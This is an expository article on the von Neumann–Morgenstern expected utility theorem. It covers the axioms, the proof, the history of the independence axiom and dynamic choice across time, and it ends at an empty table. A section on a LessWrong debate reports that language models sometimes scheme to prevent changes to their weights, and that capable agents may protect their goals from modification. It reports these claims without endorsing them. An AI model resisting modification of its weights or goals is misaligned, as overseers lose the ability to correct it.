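# The Assumptions of von Neumann–Morgenstern Expected Utility and Agents That Act over Time with Imperfect Information

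## What the theorem says and what it takes for granted

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory about choices whose results depend on chance. If an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, then each possible outcome can be given a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities and the average the gamble's expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. They argued for it mostly in words, then added the proof as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

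The agent in the theorem has a single ranking of gambles at one moment and knows all the odds. Real agents choose repeatedly. Their tastes change, they have to estimate the odds, they learn, and they sometimes forget. Whether expected utility still describes such agents, or should guide them, depends on conditions outside the four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated several of these conditions themselves.

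### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is what the agent finally gets, in as much detail as the model includes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives a single outcome probability one.

A traveller can spend the summer at the seaside (A), in the mountains (B) or at home (C). A lottery assigns probabilities to these outcomes. For example, the lottery that gives the seaside with probability 0.8 and home with probability 0.2 is written 0.8A + 0.2C. More generally, if L and N are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)N is the mixture that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers L to M, L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means that it either prefers L or is indifferent. The axioms are conditions on ≽.

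- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 with M ~ pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. For every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

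Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Someone who would refuse every gamble with any chance of death, however small the chance or large the prize, breaks this axiom. Independence requires that if the traveller prefers the seaside to the mountains, she also prefers the coin toss "heads seaside, tails home" to "heads mountains, tails home". The outcome on tails is the same in both, so it should not affect her choice.

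The notation also assumes reduction of compound lotteries, which means that the agent treats a gamble over gambles as equal to the one-step gamble with the same final odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the traveller gets the mountains or a ticket in a second draw, and the ticket gives a 0.4 chance of the seaside and a 0.6 chance of home. The agent treats this as a single gamble with a 0.5 chance of the mountains, 0.2 of the seaside and 0.3 of home. Modern textbooks often leave reduction off the list of axioms because they define a lottery as a list of final probabilities, which makes the two-step and one-step gambles the same mathematical object. This definition leaves out the time between the two draws, along with anything the agent might learn, feel or do in that time.

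### The proof by calibration

The theorem states that an agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a function u, assigning a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that L ≽ M if and only if the expected value of u under L is at least as high as under M. Routine algebra shows that anyone who ranks lotteries by an average of fixed numbers satisfies the axioms. The interesting direction is that the axioms imply such a function exists. With finitely many outcomes, each number can be found by comparing the outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes.

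Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best outcome A and a worst outcome C. If the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, any constant utility function represents its preferences. Otherwise, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

Next, a higher chance of A is always better. Suppose one gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and a second gives A with a smaller probability q and C otherwise. Both give A with probability q and C with probability 1 − p. They differ only in the remaining probability, p − q, where the first gives A and the second gives C. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence it prefers the first gamble.

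Continuity implies that for every outcome x between the best outcome A and the worst outcome C, there is some probability of A at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a gamble on A and C. There is only one such probability, because a higher chance of A would make the gamble strictly better. We define u(x) as this probability. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent to replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, and reduction makes the result equivalent to a single gamble on A and C. The chance of A in that gamble is the sum of each outcome's probability times its u, which is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers gambles with a higher chance of A, so it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

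Say the traveller likes the seaside best and home least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to the mountains and a 0.7 chance of the seaside with home otherwise. Then A = 1, C = 0 and B = 0.7. Someone offers her a choice between

- a half-half mix of seaside and mountains, and
- an 0.8 chance of the seaside, with home otherwise.

The mix has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the other gamble has 0.8, so she should take the mix. We can also compare them without utilities by replacing the mountains in the mix with the 0.7 gamble, which she finds equally good. The mix then gives her the seaside with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and home with probability 0.15, so she is choosing between a 0.85 chance and a 0.8 chance of the seaside.

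### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does any v = αu + β with α greater than zero. This positive affine transformation stretches the scale and moves its zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Expected Utility* state that if an agent is not indifferent among everything, any two linear functions that represent its preferences are related in this way. (A function is linear if the value it gives a mixture is the average of its parts' values, weighted by their probabilities.) To see why, we can stretch and shift one function until it agrees with the other at A and C. Every other lottery is as good as some gamble on A and C, so the two functions must then agree on every lottery.

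With α = 150 and β = −50, the traveller's utilities become 100 for the seaside, 55 for the mountains and −50 for home. The mix is then worth 77.5 and the gamble 70, so she still chooses the mix. Squaring the original utilities would keep the three sure outcomes in the same order but reverse her choice, because the mountains would drop to 0.49 and the mix to 0.745, below the gamble's 0.8. Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility, so the step from mountains to seaside is always three sevenths of the step from home to mountains. The level of a single utility means nothing by itself. The theorem also provides no common scale for two people, so it does not make the sum of their utilities meaningful.

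The traveller also doesn't need to have any numbers in her head. "B = 0.7" records her indifference between a sure thing and a particular gamble, so it cannot be the cause of that indifference. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences obey the axioms, whether it chooses by habit, instinct or rules of thumb, or is a machine built to compute averages from a stored table of utilities.

This reverses the order of Daniel Bernoulli's explanation. In 1738 he started with a function of wealth and proposed that people choose so as to maximize its expected value. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, describes the 1944 hypothesis as formally identical to Bernoulli's but different in interpretation, because it starts from preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little for the resulting quantity. They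 wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### Conditions in the original book

Readers have often attributed claims to the theory that its founders did not make. Fishburn's (1989) *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* re-examines the passages on utility in their book, partly because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing. These passages are mainly in section 3 of the first chapter, and much of their content is missing from the textbook list of four axioms.

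Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin with a person whose preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two imagined events. They then assume that she can also compare combinations of events with stated probabilities. A footnote gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and who is asked whether she would rather have coffee or a glass with an even chance of containing tea or milk. Her answer shows whether she prefers tea to coffee more strongly than coffee to milk. The theorem needs answers to a great many such questions. To give the mountains a utility of 0.7, for example, the traveller must be able to compare them with a gamble on the seaside at every probability from 0 to 1. She will only ever face a handful of these gambles, so her utility function rests almost entirely on hypothetical choices. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's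 answers to such questions match what they do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also placed all the imagined events at one standardized moment, preferably in the near future, to avoid dealing with preferences between events in different periods. In a footnote, they described the connections between such preferences and the theory of saving and interest as interesting but still very obscure. Because all events happen at one moment, the agent does not wait between accepting a gamble and seeing its result, and has no time to change its mind.

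Von Neumann and Morgenstern also insisted on interpreting probability as long-run frequency rather than a personal degree of confidence. They use probabilities to measure utility, so the probabilities have to be fixed first. If the traveller's 0.7 were only her own guess about a draw, her indifference would mix up how much she likes the mountains with how lucky she feels. Read strictly, then, the theorem covers roulette wheels but not elections, wars or job interviews, which happen once and have no long run. In another footnote they remark that one could axiomatize probability and preference together, and Leonard Savage published such a theory in 1954.

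Some people enjoy gambling and some hate it, apart from what they win or lose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their postulates had excluded this "utility of gambling", and concluded that the concept could not be stated without contradiction at the level of their theory. They thought the postulate that came closest to excluding it was their version of reduction, the rule that two successive draws count the same as one draw with the combined odds. A person who enjoys suspense may not treat the two as equal, because two draws provide suspense twice. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, argued that people have often misinterpreted the resulting utility functions because they paid too little attention to this restriction.

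Fishburn's *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (1980) adds a term for the thrill of gambling. The model uses one utility function to compare sure things with each other and gambles with each other, and adds the extra term when the agent compares a gamble with a sure thing. But such a term can make the agent prefer a worse option. Suppose the traveller adds a bonus of 0.05 to anything risky. A gamble with a 0.99 chance of the seaside and a 0.01 chance of the mountains has expected utility 0.997, or 1.047 with the bonus. A sure trip to the seaside is worth 1, so she prefers the gamble, even though it can't give her anything better than the seaside and might give her something worse.

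A defender of the axioms can answer that the thrill of gambling belongs in the outcome, so "the seaside, won in a draw" and "the seaside, booked in advance" are different outcomes. This accounts for the thrill, but the theorem requires a preference about every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "the seaside, won in a draw" with probability one. The agent has to rank a lottery that cannot exist, because it would make the result of a draw certain. The liking for gambling is itself open to measurement. Royden, Suppes and Walsh, in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (1959), described an experiment meant to measure the utility of gambling for individual people and then predict their further choices from it.

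Von Neumann and Morgenstern also doubted one of the axioms, completeness, which says that a person can always tell which of two situations she prefers. They found this much easier to question than the assumption that a person who can imagine two situations can also imagine a chance of each, which they thought hard to deny. In the appendix, they returned to the doubt and treated it as quite uncertain whether completeness is an appropriate idealization, or even a convenient one. They saw that without it, utility would be a vector, a list of several numbers, instead of a single number. They judged such a theory more complicated and less satisfactory, and left it for others to work out.

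### The missing axiom

Critics attack the independence axiom more than any other, but von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it in any of the three editions of their book. Fishburn and Wakker reconstructed how it was invented in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), partly from the letters and recollections of the people involved.

The utilities in the 1944 axioms, which are not yet numbers, correspond to what decision theorists now call indifference classes. An indifference class consists of a lottery and all the others that the agent finds exactly as good, and [L] denotes the class that contains L. Von Neumann and Morgenstern first mixed events with probabilities and then did the same with utilities, treating p[L] + (1 − p)[N] as obviously meaningful. It is meaningful only if mixing a member of [L] with N gives a lottery in the same class whichever member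 is chosen. In symbols, whenever L ~ L′, pL + (1 − p)N ~ pL′ + (1 − p)N must also hold. This is the form of independence that applies to indifference, and the notation assumed it before the first axiom was stated.

The book defends the step by analogy with physics. The mass of two joined bodies is the sum of their masses, so replacing one body with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker accept the mathematical analogy but do not count it as evidence, because experiments have confirmed the rule for masses but have repeatedly found violations of the corresponding rule for preferences.

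A separate argument in the book is about complementarity, as when a left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one. The possible results of a lottery exclude each other, so someone who gets either a left shoe or a right shoe never has the pair, and neither shoe can add to the value of the other. The economist Paul Samuelson did not accept independence until 1950, when long thought about the words "mutually exclusive" persuaded him. The argument does show that the results of a lottery cannot combine as goods owned together can, but it is less convincing for an agent that looks back on what it missed. A traveller who ends up at home after turning down a guaranteed trip to the mountains may feel worse than one who ends up at home without ever having had the offer, and then what she missed does affect the value of what she got. One can again write the regret into the outcome, but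 this causes the same trouble as it did for the thrill.

In 1949, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation worked out how the book had assumed independence without stating it, but hardly anyone noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published explicit versions of the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. The book states a weaker requirement, roughly that a mixture of two unequally ranked lotteries ranks between them. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage claimed that such weaker conditions were enough for expected utility, but Samuelson convinced Savage by letter that they were not. Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation of the hidden step in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their third edition in 1953 that their discussion of "natural operations" on utilities already addressed the issue. The most common version of the theorem today, which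 states independence explicitly, comes from a 1967 article by Jensen.

Once independence had been formulated separately, it could be split into simpler principles. Fishburn and Wakker list authors from the 1980s and 1990s who split it into several principles about choice over time and then rejected whichever one they found least tenable. Understanding their arguments requires a way to describe sequences of choices.

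### Choices in sequence

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. A plan, or policy, specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach.

Suppose the traveller has a 0.5 chance of getting leave from work and will learn in May whether she has it. If she does not get leave, she stays at home. If she does, she can either book the mountains or buy a standby ticket, which gives her a 0.8 chance of the seaside and otherwise leaves her at home. The tree has a chance event first, then a choice, then possibly another chance event. In March she can compare two plans, "if I get leave, book the mountains" and "if I get leave, go standby". Multiplying the probabilities along the branches turns each plan into an ordinary lottery. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the second 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so in March she prefers standby.

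When the traveller gets her leave in May, the mountains are worth 0.7 and the standby ticket 0.8, so she still prefers standby. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later choice point, it still prefers what its best initial plan prescribed there. The traveller is dynamically consistent because the branch where she gets no leave adds the same amount to both plans, and the branch where she gets it is weighted by one half in both. Comparing the plans in March must therefore give the same answer as comparing the options in May.

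This conclusion assumes that the numbers have not changed. Suppose she reads a book about alpine flowers over the spring, and by May she would be indifferent between the mountains and a 0.9 chance of the seaside, so she now books the mountains. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms in both March and May, but the theorem applies to each ranking separately and has no condition that links them. Dynamic consistency is an extra requirement. In this example it holds if she keeps the same utilities, revises her probabilities only in line with what she learns, and knows in May which point of the tree she has reached.

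In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, a player facing a long series of moves chooses a complete strategy before play begins, specifying a response to every situation that could arise. A whole game of chess thus becomes a single choice. The same method lets the theorem apply to a decision tree. The agent lists its possible plans, turns each into a lottery, and chooses the best. This assumes that the agent will later do what it chose at the start, and that it does not care when the uncertainty is resolved or in how many steps.

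The table matches the conditions to ways in which a real agent can fail to meet them.

| Condition | How a real agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | She can neither rank two careers nor call them equal, and a small rise in one salary does not settle it |
| Transitivity | He picks tea over coffee for the taste, coffee over milk for the caffeine, and milk over tea for his health |
| Continuity | She accepts no risk of death, however small, for any amount of money |
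| Independence | He pays extra for certainty, and stops paying once both options have become risky |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | She treats two draws in a row differently from one draw with the same final odds |
| All events at one moment | He must decide how much to save before he learns what he has won |
| Probabilities known as long-run frequencies | She bets on an urn without knowing its proportions |
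| Preferences over imagined events | He answers a hypothetical question one way and acts the other way |
| No pleasure or pain in gambling itself | She buys a lottery ticket for the week of suspense |
| Dynamic consistency | He plans in the morning to stop at one drink and orders a third in the evening |
| Knowing which choice point one has reached | She cannot remember whether she has already taken the turning |

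## Ulysses and the sirens: preferences that change between choices

The traveller who read about alpine flowers did not know in March that her tastes would change by May, but Ulysses, in Homer's *Odyssey*, knows in advance how his preferences will change. His route home to Ithaca passes an island of sirens, whose singing makes any sailor who hears it want to stay. He would like to hear the song and then sail on, but he expects that hearing it will make him want to stay too.

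The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents Ulysses' problem as a decision tree with two choice points. In the harbour, he can order his crew to tie him to the mast. The ship then takes him home, somewhat humiliated, and he has nothing further to decide. Or he can sail free and choose at the island between staying and going home. The utilities below are illustrative, but the harbour column follows the order of preference in the story.

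| Outcome | Utility in the harbour | Utility at the island |
|---|---|---|
| Home, having sailed free | 1 | 0.3 |
| Home, tied to the mast | 0.8 | 0 |
| Life on the island | 0 | 1 |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser ignores his future changes of preference. Naive Ulysses compares all three outcomes by the utilities he has in the harbour, ranks sailing home free first, and sets out untied. At the island his utilities have changed, so he stays, which is the outcome he ranked last when he set out.

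A sophisticated chooser plans around his future changes of preference by working backward from the end of the decision tree. Ulysses sees that he would stay if he reached the island untied, so he rules out the path that leads home from there. The remaining options are the mast, worth 0.8, and staying on the island, worth 0, so he has himself tied to the mast. If he is unsure what he would do and assigns probability p to sailing on after he hears the song, sailing free is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so he should go untied only if p is above 0.8. Naive Ulysses acts as if p were 1. His harbour ranking also satisfies the four axioms, but he has a false belief about what he will do.

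A resolute chooser sticks to his first plan even if his preferences later change. A resolute Ulysses sails without being tied to the mast, hears the song, wants to stay, and goes home anyway. He gets the outcome he most preferred before he sailed.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond used a tree of the same shape to describe a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Her first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it harms her, her second is to refuse it, and her last is to become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to carry on. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito shows that the naive chooser becomes an addict, the sophisticated one refuses the drug, and the resolute one takes it and stops on schedule. Hardly anyone would advise her to follow the resolute plan, since it relies on the self-control that addiction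 weakens.

Even if people can be resolute, it is unclear what it means to choose against one's preferences. Suppose Ulysses prefers, all things considered, to stay on the island. If he cares about keeping his resolutions, his preferences should already reflect that, and if he cares enough, he will prefer to leave. If his training makes him sail on regardless of what he prefers, then he has no choice at the island, and the decision tree should not show one there. The decision theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes both points and concludes that a rational agent chooses in the sophisticated way.

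Defenders of resolute choice answer with cases in which sophisticated agents do badly. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin makes you ill for a day but does no lasting harm. You will have the money, or not, hours before it is time to drink, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this now, so it is hard to form the intention, and you miss out on the million. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen say that rational people follow whichever way of deliberating serves their concerns best, even when it requires an action that does not. Someone who keeps to her plans gets the million, so in their view she is rational to drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), some philosophers find this conclusion so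 implausible that they count it against the theory.

The toxin puzzle also differs from Ulysses' problem. The person holding the glass is glad to have the million, so being resolute benefits her by her own preferences both at midnight and in the afternoon, whereas Ulysses at the island gets nothing he wants by leaving. Michael Bratman holds the more modest view that we should usually stick to a plan if, once it was over, we would regret having abandoned it. This gives someone who plans to save for retirement but keeps spending the money a reason to save, because she will be sorry later. It gives Ulysses no reason to leave if the enchantment never wears off, because he will never regret having stayed. The best-known defences of resolute choice concern people who violate independence, such as those who make the Allais choices, rather than people whose tastes change.

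### What the axioms leave open

If Ulysses compares lotteries by their expected utilities both in the harbour and at the island, he satisfies all four axioms each time. The theorem then gives one utility function, u₀, for the harbour and another, u₁, for the island. As with the traveller in March and May, no axiom links the two rankings, so u₀ and u₁ can differ in any way.

Transitivity applies only to preferences held at the same time, so Ulysses doesn't violate it by preferring home to the island and later the island to home.

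The missing condition is that u₁ must be a positive affine transformation of u₀ on the outcomes Ulysses can still reach, that is, u₁ = αu₀ + β with α > 0. Otherwise his preferences over those outcomes change. When he arrives untied, he can still reach two outcomes, sailing home free and life on the island. Their harbour and island utilities are related by u₁ = −0.7u₀ + 1, so α is negative and his preference between them has reversed. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent must have a positive α needs an argument from outside the theorem.

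A sophisticated agent can still violate this condition. Ulysses carries out the plan he adopts, but he needs the ropes because he expects to prefer something else at the island.

### Ten on Monday or fifteen on Tuesday

Preferences can also reverse just because time passes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who makes the best plan for her future spending will follow it if she learns nothing new and her expectations about her desires and means all come true. He found that in general she will not. He began the paper with the lines in which Ulysses asks to be bound.

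Suppose a person gives full weight to today's satisfaction and half weight to anything later. She can have 10 units of satisfaction on Monday or 15 on Tuesday. On Sunday, both are in the future, so Monday's reward is worth 5 to her and Tuesday's 7.5, and she plans to wait. On Monday, the 10 counts in full and the 15 is still worth 7.5, so she takes the 10. If she ranks lotteries over the two rewards by their expected discounted value, she satisfies all four axioms on both days, even though she abandons her plan.

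Strotz traced the reversal to discounting by distance from the present, not to valuing a particular date for its own sake. If someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the date matters to him as much in March as in August. But if he cares about it more because it is getting closer, its weight changes relative to other dates.

Let w(d) be the weight an agent gives to satisfaction d days away, with w(0) = 1. The weight of Tuesday relative to Monday is w(2)/w(1) on Sunday and w(1)/w(0) on Monday. If these ratios differ, the agent will reverse its plan for some rewards. The same applies to every later pair of neighbouring days, so to rule out reversals for all rewards, each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor k, which makes w(d) = kᵈ. The example breaks this rule because the first day of delay halves the weight and the second leaves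 it unchanged.

With a constant factor of 0.8, the rewards are worth 8 and 9.6 on Sunday, and 10 and 12 on Monday, so she waits. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 5 and 3.75 on Sunday, and 10 and 7.5 on Monday, so she plans to take the 10 and does. Every Sunday value is k times the Monday value, so the two are related by the positive affine transformation that Ulysses lacks, with α = k and β = 0. Strotz called this the harmony case and showed that in his model it is the only kind of discounting under which people always confirm their plans. A person can care almost nothing about next week and still be consistent in this sense, provided she discounts every day at the same steep rate.

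Strotz suspected that most people are born giving extra weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. Later experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice suggest that humans and other animals discount future rewards in a way that reverses their preferences. They prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but switch as the smaller one gets close.

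Strotz described the same two remedies that Ulysses has for people who know this about themselves. They can precommit by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or they can use what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, economists had already noticed people paying to restrain their own impulses. Alfred Marshall observed that poor people preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts, although buying more at once would have been cheaper. Strotz was the first to explain such purchases by the shape of the discount function. His examples included savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest.

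In the example, the person would pay up to 2.5 on Sunday for a lock that keeps Monday's reward out of her reach. If a locksmith charges her 2, she expects 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, which is better than the 5 she gets without the lock. On Monday, the locksmith unexpectedly returns and offers to open the lock for another 2. She accepts, because 10 − 2 = 8 is better than waiting for 7.5. She has now paid 4 for a reward she could have had for nothing, which is worse by both days' rankings than never having met the locksmith. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own ranking. Decision theorists usually use money pumps to argue that people who violate an axiom are irrational, but this person has violated none of the axioms.

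### Whether rationality binds a person across time

Strotz thought that being in conflict with one's future self was not obviously irrational, provided one took the conflict into account, but that it was irrational to follow an old plan just because it used to be the best. He called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides up the yearly income of an estate, knowing that he will be the next to die. Each head of the family has his own favourites, and economics does not identify any one of them as the true judge of what the family wants.

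Brian Hedden has developed this picture into a theory of rationality. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist in middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20, he can sign a binding contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20, he prefers to sign regardless of what his older self will do, because his donation will either help the left or cancel out a donation to the right. At 60, he will prefer to donate to the right for the same kind of reason. The two donations cancel out and cost him the whole inheritance, although at both ages he would have preferred neither donation to both.

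Foresight helps Ulysses but not the nobleman, because knowing that he will donate later only gives the nobleman another reason to donate now. His younger and older selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hedden thinks it doesn't follow that the nobleman is irrational. Rationality concerns which of its options an agent should take, and Hedden argues that an option has to be something the agent can do and believes it can do. In his view, only decisions the agent can make right now meet this standard. The 20-year-old can decide whether to sign, but he can't decide what he will do at 60. On this view, the pair of donations was never an option for him at either age, so he didn't choose it irrationally.

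Hedden applied the same idea to beliefs in *Time-slice rationality* (2015). Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the two central claims of Hedden's later book. The first is that each requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that when you work out what you should do or think now, your beliefs about your attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, Ulysses at the island has no more duty to his earlier self than to a stranger with the same wish.

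DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends this view against the intuition that a person can simply decide for her later self. Suppose a man is stranded in a desert, and a driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. In the desert, he would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, so one might ask why he doesn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies that we could ask the same of the man's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. If the driver, who is frail and harmless, met her in the city and demanded that she burn $5, doing so would not help her son, who is already safe. The man in the city is in the same position. If his earlier self really could bind him, he should have done so, but DiGiovanni denies that merely intending to pay is enough.

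The time-slice view undermines money-pump arguments for the VNM axioms. If a sequence of choices cannot make anyone irrational, then money pumps do not show that intransitive preferences are irrational, and Hedden accepts this. So anyone who uses a money pump to defend the axioms has to allow that rationality applies across time in some way.

Critics of Hedden argue that it does. Podgorski (2016) points to reasoning, which takes time and is judged as a whole. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden concedes that there might be requirements on such processes, but only ones that derive from more basic requirements on single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement over time, which is to fill in the details of a partial plan. Someone who decides to go to the seaside but never chooses a train seems to have gone wrong, although there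 may have been no day on which she had to choose.

Sergio Tenenbaum goes further and holds that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, a claim that Andreou examines. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman give the example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing determines whether she finishes the memo, but enough of them together will prevent her from finishing. This can happen without any change of preference, since she wants the memo finished the whole time.

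These examples support a requirement to coordinate with oneself more than a requirement to keep the same preferences. The nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60 can both see that they would do better to keep the money, so their choices went wrong by a standard they share. Ulysses has no such standard, because what he wants in the harbour is the opposite of what he wants at the island. A rule against changing one's basic preferences would settle his case, but it would also forbid the nobleman to change his politics and would favour whichever views he held first.

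### Whether the theorem needs a mind that persists

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raised a related question on the forum LessWrong in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* By a VNM agent she means an entity that has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the most expected utility, for as long as its hardware works. This is a much stronger condition than satisfying the axioms. Ulysses satisfies the axioms at each of his two choices, but he is not a VNM agent in her sense because his preferences change between them.

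Salamon noticed that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, much as a VNM agent would, and that people sometimes try to protect their goals too. She asked whether all minds come to resemble VNM agents as they get smarter. She guessed that minds can follow several simple patterns, each of which reinforces itself for a while, and that people and models copy the VNM pattern partly because others have told them it is rational. She offered a market economy as a possible alternative. It has no fixed utility function, because wealth keeps moving between people with different goals. It also violates independence, a point she took from Scott Garrabrant. People who care a lot about a possible flood spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if the flood doesn't come. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy as a whole favours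 if there is no flood.

One commenter replied that Dutch book arguments are reason enough to be VNM-rational. (A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.) However unsure he is about his deeper values, he won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he really likes taxis. Salamon answered with a list of assumptions which she suspected were not always good approximations:

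- nothing outside the agent rewards or punishes it for how it runs its mind, and it can choose whatever it likes without losing control of itself;
- independence holds;
- the agent cares only about the external world and not about how it makes decisions;
- its thoughts refer accurately to the things it wants.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the axioms rely only on independence and are compatible with the failure of the rest. Salamon replied that the axioms refer to an "agent" with "preferences", which she found hard to interpret without a persistent mind that has beliefs about outcomes and acts on its preferences. Another commenter, Mateusz, thought that without a persistent agent, calling something VNM-irrational makes no more sense than saying that an abstract mathematical structure is "no longer wet". Salamon felt that people in the thread were talking past each other.

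Habryka and Salamon were partly discussing different things. Habryka's objection is correct about the theorem itself. A mind that existed for one second could have a ranking of lotteries that satisfied every axiom, and it would therefore have a utility function. Salamon's assumptions matter when someone uses the theorem to predict or judge behaviour. To conclude that an agent with a utility function today will pursue the same ends next year, we have to assume that its preferences persist. Even measuring the function takes many comparisons, and if the ranking changes halfway through, the numbers may fit neither the old ranking nor the new one.

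One of Salamon's critics proposed that the real test of VNM rationality is, roughly, whether someone can Dutch-book you. This test, too, reveals a flaw in your ranking only if the ranking stays the same from the first trade to the last. The person who paid the locksmith twice fails the test without violating an axiom on either day. So does someone who takes a taxi to San Francisco, changes her mind about where she wants to be, and takes another one back.

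Perhaps a capable agent would make its own preferences persist. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the thread that an agent that cares about something is unlikely to change itself to stop caring, because that plan would score badly by its present preferences. He thinks this applies to most kinds of desires, including the desire to follow norms or be helpful. Ulysses in the harbour fits the argument well, since he gives up 0.2 of utility to stop his later self from acting on new preferences.

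But an agent may want to control its later self and be unable to, or have to give up too much to do it. Salamon's examples include rulers who lose power after choosing unpopular policies, dieters who lose control of themselves, and companies that have to pay heavily if they want brilliant young scientists to be creative without disrupting the company's goals. There can also be good reasons to let one's goals change. A commenter pointed to a list in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which includes the case where other powerful agents can partly read one's mind and respond to what they find. Byrnes expected some of the practical obstacles to matter less for an advanced AI that can modify itself in ways humans can't. Salamon was not sure. Unlike Ulysses, who knew what the song would do to him, such a system would still be making discoveries, in mathematics for example, and she doubted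 that it could always predict them well enough to stop them from unsettling its goals.

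## Saving before the result of a gamble is known

Ulysses gave up his plan because his tastes changed. But even an agent whose tastes never change can make choices that no utility function over money can describe, if it has to spend some of the money before it knows how much it will have. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not cover this case because they treated all events as happening at the same moment.

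### One gamble with two values

Suppose a saver lives for two periods and earns no interest. She values her spending at ln(spending now) + ln(spending later), where ln is the natural logarithm, so she prefers to spread her money evenly. A fair coin toss sets her lifetime wealth at either 50 or 150.

If the coin lands before she spends anything, she divides her wealth in half and spends 25 each time if she loses or 75 each time if she wins. Her expected utility is ½ × 2 ln 25 + ½ × 2 ln 75, which is about 7.536. A sure wealth of w gives her a utility of 2 ln(w/2), so she values the gamble the same as a sure 2√(25 × 75), or about 86.6.

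If the coin lands after the first period, she has to pick one amount c to spend first, whatever the coin will show. She chooses c to maximize

ln c + ½ ln(50 − c) + ½ ln(150 − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives c² − 150c + 3750 = 0, and the root below 50 is about 31.7. The expected utility is then about 7.296, the same as a sure wealth of 76.8 would give.

| | Coin lands before the first spending | Coin lands after it |
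|---|---|---|
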